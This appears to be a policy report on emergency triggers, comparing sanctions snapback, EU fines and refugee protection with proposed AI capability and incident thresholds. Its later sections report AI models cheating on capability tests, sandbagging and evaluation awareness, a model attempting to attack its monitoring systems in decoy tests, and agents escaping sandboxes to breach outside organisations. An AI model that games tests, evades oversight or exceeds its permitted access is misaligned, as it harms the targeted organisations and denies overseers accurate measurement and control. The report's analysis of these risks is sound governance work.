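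The sanctions did not bring Iran back to the deal's terms either. In July 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said it could no longer fully monitor the country's programme. The war that began in February makes it impossible to tell what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

The drafters of the snapback made the sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They left the chair, the listings and the expert panel under the ordinary rules, which let Russia and China block each of them. The sanctions legally returned within 30 days, but those two governments have since prevented most of the follow-up.

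### Why Spain and Portugal paid nothing

The EU's reverse vote on fines failed at an earlier stage, before ministers had anything to vote against. Euro-area governments promise to keep their annual deficits below 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and EU finance ministers can fine those that persistently exceed the limit. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked ministers to take further steps against France and Germany. The proposal got too few votes, and ministers suspended the procedure instead. The Commission went to court, which annulled part of the ministers' decision but could not make them vote for the Commission's recommendations.

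In 2011, during the euro crisis, the EU adopted a regulation meant to prevent another one. A fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority means 55 per cent of the voting states, representing 65 per cent of their population. Only euro members vote, excluding the country concerned. In 2016 this left 18 voters in a case against Spain or Portugal, so at least ten had to reject a fine to stop it.

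Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1 per cent of GDP against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 per cent against 2.5. On 12 July 2016 ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action, a finding that still needed an ordinary qualified majority. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP, which would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

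But the regulation also let the Commission recommend reducing or cancelling a fine if a government gave good reasons. Spain and Portugal both wrote to the Commission, and on 27 July it recommended a fine of zero. Ministers let the recommendation stand. They could have blocked it only by voting to reject it, so the reverse vote, which the EU had introduced to protect fines, protected a decision not to impose one.

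The reform assumed that the Commission would want to enforce the rules and that ministers would try to stop it. In 2016 neither the Commission nor the ministers wanted to enforce them. The Commission consists of one politician from each member state, and it had already put off its assessment until after Spain's June election. Britain had just voted to leave the EU, Spain and Portugal were recovering from deep recessions, and a fine would have added to the deficits it was supposed to punish. Even the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually the strictest of the ministers, reportedly lobbied commissioners against fining Spain.

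The decision not to fine Portugal and Spain is easy to defend as economic policy. Portugal's deficit fell below 3 per cent in 2016 and Spain's in 2018, and both had left the procedure by 2019. But it was a discouraging test of the trigger, because ministers had officially found that the two countries had failed to act and the prescribed consequence still did not follow. The EU has fined governments under the same regulation only for misreporting their statistics, Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018.

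### The directive that nobody used until 2022

The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after wars in Bosnia and Kosovo had driven hundreds of thousands of people into western Europe. It lets people who flee in large numbers live and work in the EU at once, without separate asylum decisions. The trigger is a "mass influx" of displaced people from a specific country or area, with no numerical threshold. The Commission must propose activation, and ministers must then approve it by a qualified majority.

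Italy and Malta asked for activation in 2011, when people fled the upheavals in Tunisia and Libya, but without success. In 2015 more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe, and EU countries registered about 1.2 million first-time asylum applicants. The Commission still made no proposal, so ministers had nothing to vote on.

Costs and incentives seem to best explain why ministers did not activate the measure for the arrivals of 2015. Governments feared that a guaranteed right to stay and work would attract more people, and states that few refugees had reached saw no benefit in a measure that might send them more. The usual explanation is that the arrivals did not meet the definition because they came from Syria, Afghanistan, Iraq and many other countries, and so were not one group. But about 360,000 of the asylum applicants were Syrians, and ministers could have covered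 them alone.

A vote in September 2015 suggests that the Commission might have found a majority. Ministers approved a plan to move 120,000 asylum seekers out of the most burdened countries, outvoting Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania. Together with an earlier decision, this brought the target to 160,000, but only about 35,000 people had moved by the time the scheme wound down, and Hungary and Poland took nobody. Slovakia and Hungary challenged the decision in court and lost, and the EU's court ruled in 2020 that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken the law. A majority that activates a measure over a minority's objections cannot easily make that minority carry it out.

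In 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the directive. Then Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed activation on 2 March, and ministers adopted it on 4 March, unanimously, although a qualified majority would have been enough. The definition and the voting rule were the same as in 2015, but almost everything else had changed:

- The people came from one country, and at least 650,000 had arrived within a week.
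- Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa and travel on to friends and relatives, so no scheme had to assign them to countries.
- Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Romania, which had resisted sharing refugees, were now the countries that people reached first.
- Governments saw receiving Ukrainians as part of opposing Russia, and many voters identified with them in a way they had not with Syrians.

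In 2015, the countries under most pressure were not the ones that would have had to help. In 2022, the governments that had been the main opponents of anything like the EU's Temporary Protection Directive needed it themselves. The directive was therefore of little use until governments' interests aligned, and then it was activated quickly. Protection has also been hard to end. The directive's text seems to allow three years, but by July 2025 ministers had extended protection to March 2027, five years in total.

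### The Emergency Platform that states declined

Each of these triggers covers one kind of emergency. In March 2023 Guterres proposed a far broader Emergency Platform for what he called complex global shocks, such as pandemics, climate disasters, attacks in cyberspace, events in outer space and unforeseen shocks. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate the Platform when a shock was large enough. He would then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited period and press them for commitments.

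The Platform would have had no power to order governments to do anything, but many states objected to it, including Russia and a number of developing countries. They did not want one official deciding what counted as a global shock, and the proposal did not specify how large a shock had to be. Some feared that the Platform would be used to interfere in their internal affairs, or that it would take over work that belonged to the Security Council, the General Assembly or specialised agencies such as the WHO. Others asked how it would be funded and whether powerful donors would dominate the meetings.

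In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments defined a complex global shock and specified that an armed conflict is not one by itself. But they asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. They refused to authorize an official in advance to decide on their behalf that an emergency existed, though the practical loss was modest because Guterres could already call a meeting without the Assembly's permission.

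### Where to place the decision

The cases divide mainly by who has to act for the trigger to take effect:

| Rule | Case | Who starts it | Who can stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Snapback | Any participant in the deal | Nine Council votes and no veto | Sanctions returned in law, but two permanent members reject them |
| Staff, with a reverse vote | EU deficit fines | Commission, after ministers make a finding | Qualified majority of ministers | Commission set the fines at zero |
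| Vote | Temporary Protection Directive | Commission proposal and qualified majority | Either of them, by not acting | Unused in 2015, adopted in eight days in 2022 |
| One official | Emergency Platform (proposed) | Secretary-General | No one under the original proposal | Governments declined to grant the power |

The IEA's founders argued for delegating to staff because officials are neutral, neither gaining nor losing oil. The European reformers of 2011 reasoned in much the same way about fines. But the Commission's retreat shows that staff who are independent of any one government can still be sensitive to what governments as a group will tolerate. The WHO's Director-General has been bolder, declaring an emergency in May 2026 before convening his committee, but his declaration did not oblige any government to pay or give anything up. Officials are more likely to hesitate when a trigger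 would impose large burdens on the governments that appoint them, which is when an emergency trigger is most valuable.

Experts are harder to pressure, and their findings carry more weight. The inspectors' figures were the most solid part of the European complaint against Iran, and the famine committee published its findings on Gaza despite the objections of a government at war there. But none of these expert bodies can impose a duty, so there is no evidence of how long their independence would last if billions of dollars followed automatically from their findings. Experts also need access, which a government can refuse, as Iran has done to the inspectors. Treating a refusal as grounds for a finding would reduce the incentive to refuse, but it would also punish governments that refused for innocent reasons.

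The snapback's defenders favour letting a single state act because a group of reluctant states then cannot block a warranted activation. That advantage is the reason the sanctions came back at all. But letting one state act also makes false alarms more likely, since the state that complains also judges the complaint. In 2020 a government that had already abandoned the deal tried to use the snapback, and was stopped only by a dispute over the word "participant". The two attempts have produced one activation that almost nobody accepted and one that two permanent members reject. Requiring the complaint to rest on an independent finding, such as an inspectors' report that a stated limit had been passed, would have left less room for argument, but it would not have answered the objection about skipped procedures.

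Russia and China agreed to the snapback in 2015 because the sanctions would fall on Iran. Governments give up a veto much more readily when the measures would affect someone else. Finance ministers voting on Spain's fine knew that their own country might be next, and interior ministers considering the directive in 2015 knew that they might have to take in more refugees. Governments therefore find it harder to agree on a trigger that burdens every member, such as the IEA's compulsory cuts.

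Most governments prefer to require a vote, and this option has the best claim to legitimacy. It also tends to produce compliance, since states that voted for a measure usually mean to carry it out, as they did for Ukrainians in 2022. But a trigger that requires a vote adds little to what governments would have done without one. The EU's Temporary Protection Directive saved time in 2022, when ministers had days to decide, because the rights and the legal text were ready, but it did not change governments' positions in 2015.

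A reverse vote looks like the best compromise on paper, but the European experience shows that it protects a recommendation only after somebody has made one. If an official has discretion to recommend nothing, as the European Commission did, governments that dislike the measure can lobby that official and never have to vote in public. Under the IEA's treaty too, oil sharing does not go ahead by default unless the Secretariat makes a finding. A stricter design would apply the reverse vote to the finding as well, and would require an official who declines to act to publish the reasons by a fixed date. It would also cover decisions that follow activation, such as appointing monitors and renewing their mandate, because Russia and China could prevent enforcement of the sanctions on Iran just by blocking those decisions.

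## Can a level of AI capability serve as a trigger?

Every decision rule depends on a finding, and it is unclear what anyone would measure to make one about AI. Barrels of oil and tonnes of krill were established quantities long before governments attached triggers to them, but there is no agreed unit for what an AI system can do. Regulators and companies have tried several substitutes. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have also set themselves capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions are due. In 2026 OpenAI reached the highest threshold in its own rules.

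### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a measure known as training compute. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing such risk.

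When a developer reserves chips to train a model, it knows how much compute the training will use, so a compute trigger can take effect before training starts. This is an advantage over tests of ability, which can find a dangerous ability only once a model has it.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that a more capable model can take less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about five months earlier. OpenAI had found that, at that stage, extra training on reasoning problems improved its models more than a larger initial run would. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, but a threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have caught only the weaker one.

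A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. If that trend continued for three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 operations with about 4.4 × 10^23. The AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold, while the krill commission has never managed to update its 620,000-tonne trigger.

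Compute works better as a filter than as a measure of danger, and the EU uses it roughly that way. Companies whose models exceed the compute threshold must look for danger, and they then decide, under the Commission's supervision, what counts as dangerous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks these companies to define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities. METR (2025), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has published a sample company framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter.

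### The length of task a model can complete

METR's own metric comes closer to measuring ability. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This "50 per cent time horizon" is in hours, which makes it look well suited to a trigger. Governments could agree that stricter rules apply once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week.

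OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have made that rule very hard to apply. METR (2026) reported in June that the model tried to cheat more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, and that the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. R&D World gives the three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | Passes a 40-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|
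| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Yes |

Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

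METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a program that tricks its way past the tests. In a trigger, however, the rule would make a model that cheats more appear less capable and so less likely to face restrictions. Counting cheating as success would be more cautious but could restrict a model for exploiting a badly written test. The drafters would have to choose between these rules beforehand, and they could hardly have foreseen how much the choice would matter. They would also have to renew the tasks constantly, because 270 hours is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

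Imprecise measurements matter less while a model is far below a threshold. In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step from its predecessors. The problem grows as models approach the threshold, when accurate measurement is most needed to decide whether the trigger has been met.

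### Benchmarks and a proposed common measure

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of problems, but the score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard software, and at 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A trigger set at 80 per cent would have been met only in the second set-up. A rule could specify the standard software, which would make scores comparable between companies, but customers and attackers would use whichever software works best.

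Benchmarks also become outdated. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A treaty that named the original benchmark would by then have relied on a test that could no longer distinguish between strong models.

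OpenAI has since proposed another measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted limits across the industry based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The formula is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. If it gave the first token a probability of 50 per cent and the second 12.5 per cent, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a model would cross a threshold when its perplexity fell below it.

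OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is appealing because it improves smoothly and, unlike a benchmark score, never reaches a maximum. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki conceded that perplexity has serious limits, because its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from training a model to reason step by step. Those gains let GPT-5 overtake GPT-4.5 with less compute, so perplexity would share one of the main weaknesses of compute as a measure.

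OpenAI has published perplexity figures over time, but they were measured on its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Publishing the test text would let outsiders check the figures, but developers could then train on it. An independent body could keep the text secret and run every company's models on it, if the companies gave it access.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

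A more direct approach is to test whether a model can do the things people fear, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The result depends on how well testers draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, and a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers may undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, give it tools, let it run longer or train it further on the task.

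OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what others may later achieve. Later results can be much higher, as on ARC-AGI-3, where better software alone added 37 percentage points to the same model's score.

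A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's framework calls deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and requires testers either to overcome it or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have done.

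The same doubt applies when a model behaves well in a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built decoy tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Astra's result may reflect better training, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognised the decoys would produce the same result, and OpenAI's post does not discuss that possibility.

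### What "cannot rule out" means

Breaking into a hardened browser proves that a model can do it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it poorly. Companies have therefore begun to act when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with biological weapons.

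Taken literally, the phrase would cover almost any capable model, because no test rules anything out completely. In practice it must mean that the remaining probability is too high to accept. Suppose 10 of 100 similar models have a dangerous ability. A good test catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Of the 83 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, or 2.4 per cent. With poor elicitation the test catches only 4 of the 10, so 87 models pass and 6 of them are dangerous, or 6.9 per cent.

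If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the rule from the first section is to act when the probability that the model has the ability is above 4.8 per cent. The good test would then rule the ability out and the poor one would not, although the model showed no sign of danger in either. This standard gives developers a reason to test well, since weak tests leave them with restrictions they might have avoided. But it does so only if somebody states the acceptable probability, which OpenAI has not published, and checks the quality of the testing. Otherwise a developer can run weak tests and still claim to have ruled the ability out.

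### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

The Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

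The consequence, the strictest in the document, was that OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Read closely, this means the halt would last only until the standards were written. A separate rule required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as at release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

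In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting it when the threshold came into view:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra; paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run was still on hold |
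| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Found that Astra was Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began a restricted release |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the first announcement came the morning after the company reached its conclusion. That is faster than any finding about an epidemic or oil shortage in the earlier sections. OpenAI moved the remaining work to isolated computers and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

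The slowdown was only partial, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements and continued, while a "significant number" of other tasks remained paused. The halt was not yet strictly required, because OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. When it confirmed the level 25 days later, it declared in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient, so the clause that would have stopped development never clearly applied.

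This could mean that the trigger worked well, because the first warning gave the company time to build protections before the formal finding. Under the framework, staff should start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But this also lets a developer avoid a halt by delaying the finding until it is satisfied with its safeguards, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart from the dates alone.

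The evidence for the finding was substantial. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. Those are two types of target, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether that success would carry over to others. Its judgement went against its immediate commercial interest, although calling a model too dangerous for general use also advertises how powerful it is.

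It is harder to assess whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model and had to be stopped by classifiers that watch for abuse or by limits on who could use the advanced functions. The framework sets no numerical standard for any of these layers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had already called the standard for the lower, High level "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability.

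OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might wrongly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A false alarm would place these burdens on the developer and its customers, whereas a cyberattack would mostly harm other people.

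The framework's role in the slowdown is also uncertain. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in of July, while *Path to Astra* mentions only the break-in. A company with no framework might also have paused after such an embarrassment. The framework probably affected OpenAI's disclosures more than the pause, because it set a public definition that the company had to report against.

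### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general argument for such thresholds in 2024, calling them if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model can do a stated dangerous thing, its developer must have stated protections in place or stop. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he had a personal interest in the subject, but his argument does not depend on trusting any company.

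The main attraction of a capability trigger is that people can agree to it while disagreeing about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away gives up little by promising precautions for when it arrives, and someone who expects it next year gets the precautions in time. The reasoning for agreeing on oil sharing before an embargo is similar. Capability triggers also avoid slowing harmless systems, and they help engineers decide which protections to build first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds of this kind.

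The critics' case has grown stronger since then, mostly because of what developers did as models became more capable. Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The February 2026 revision dropped that pledge, and the company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, when OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said a pause on its own most capable models would not be needed if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

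OpenAI's framework has a similar exit clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

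Both companies reasonably worried that a developer stopping alone would lose money and influence over the technology, while a rival a few months behind might create the same danger anyway. The same reasoning implies that one company's commitment is least reliable when keeping it would mean the greatest losses. The IEA's founders dealt with this problem by requiring every member to cut consumption at the same time. A company cannot bind its competitors, and antitrust law may limit what companies can agree among themselves.

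One critic also doubts that outsiders can tell whether a company has paused. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that nobody will see the new start. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it was not a response to any threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident or concern had prompted it, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped the rule that would have required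 a pause.

### Thresholds that bind every developer

By late 2026 both companies wanted common rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published with the announcement of the delay, proposes principles for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements than cap companies' compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay does not propose values for them.

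He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a much more capable model to help build the next generation, except for safety work. A period of days is easy to check, but someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable" than the last.

OpenAI's post of the same day also gives few figures. It proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first test would be of how well people can monitor a model, since monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. The post concedes that applying the standards will always take some judgement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that a slowdown in one country would be too short to make the risks very small,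 and that doing so would probably take an international agreement.

The speed of progress is another possible indicator, which OpenAI's framework already uses. It treats AI as Critical for self-improvement if a leap between generations of models takes a fifth of the time that a similar leap took in 2024, for several months running. This is one of the few numbers in its thresholds, but it confirms the danger only after months of very fast progress. The framework calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. After Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to its internal data and staff, METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. That estimate used a different baseline and measure from OpenAI's, so it can't be used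 to judge how close Anthropic is to a fivefold speed-up. But it shows that outsiders can measure the pace of progress when a company gives them access.

The company still sets the terms of that kind of access. METR notes in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the evaluation used confidential information. The report was still published, although it was unflattering. But if an inspector's finding would impose a halt on a company, that company could not have the final say over publication. Amodei's proposal would give the inspections to government agencies or testers they license.

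Some of these duties could also apply without a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company hopes that this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, the detailed argument that regulators expect for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The developer would have to show each time that continuing was safe, so nobody would first need to find that a model had become dangerous. This would burden every frontier run, including runs of models that turn out to be harmless, and someone independent would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough.

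## Can an AI incident serve as a trigger?

A trigger based on incidents would avoid most of the arguments about measuring what a model can do, because an incident has already happened and nobody has to infer it from test scores. It would still need a rule for which incidents count, and companies would have to report them. Governments wrote such a rule for nuclear accidents in 1986.

### The nuclear model

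A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after the first three states had accepted it, as an IAEA circular records. A state must at once notify any other state that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident meets three conditions:

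1. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
2. The release has crossed a border or may do so.
3. It could be of "radiological safety significance for another State".

The Convention lists the facilities it covers, including the power sources of satellites, but it does not define the phrase in the third condition. The country that had the accident therefore judges how much it matters to its neighbours. In the autumn of 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Later analysis pointed to a plant in Russia's southern Urals. Russia denied this, and no government ever notified the others. The amounts were too small to harm anyone in Europe, so a state that kept quiet could have argued that it had broken no rule.

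A second instrument grades events after they happen. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). The scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends the IAEA a rating for any American event at level 2 or above, and for any that attracts international public interest, according to the NRC's *Event scale*. The public-interest test means a regulator cannot stay silent about a widely reported event by rating it low.

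An INES rating does not oblige anyone to act. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, describes the scale as a way to help specialists, the media and the public communicate, and countries base their emergency plans on separate criteria. They are right to do so, because ratings lag behind events. Japan ordered the first evacuations around the Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011. It rated the accident at level 4 the next day, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April.

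### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require reports of AI incidents. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy held in a database of AI laws, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

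- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
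- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require that someone has been hurt or that property has been destroyed on a huge scale. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet harmed anyone with it, this law would not require the developer to report the theft.

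Developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so putting off a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. But the definition of an incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)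 Act* is almost word for word the same as California's. The 2026 amendment that aligned the two also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

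The Act also contains a trigger that does not require an accident. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, have the developer restrict or withdraw it, but it does not have to act. Since the Commission could open the same inquiry without an alert, the panel mainly makes inaction harder to justify. California's system is still weaker, because only developers have to report and the state has few powers to respond.

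### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents made public between July and September give these definitions a hard test:

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website | May | Reuters reported it in September | More than three months |
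| An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | The government received a report on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 5 days to disclosure, 9 to attribution |

In the quickest case, the victim detected the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face found it and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection.

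At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for the state's law to apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that the law did not cover the German case or the breaches at other developers either.

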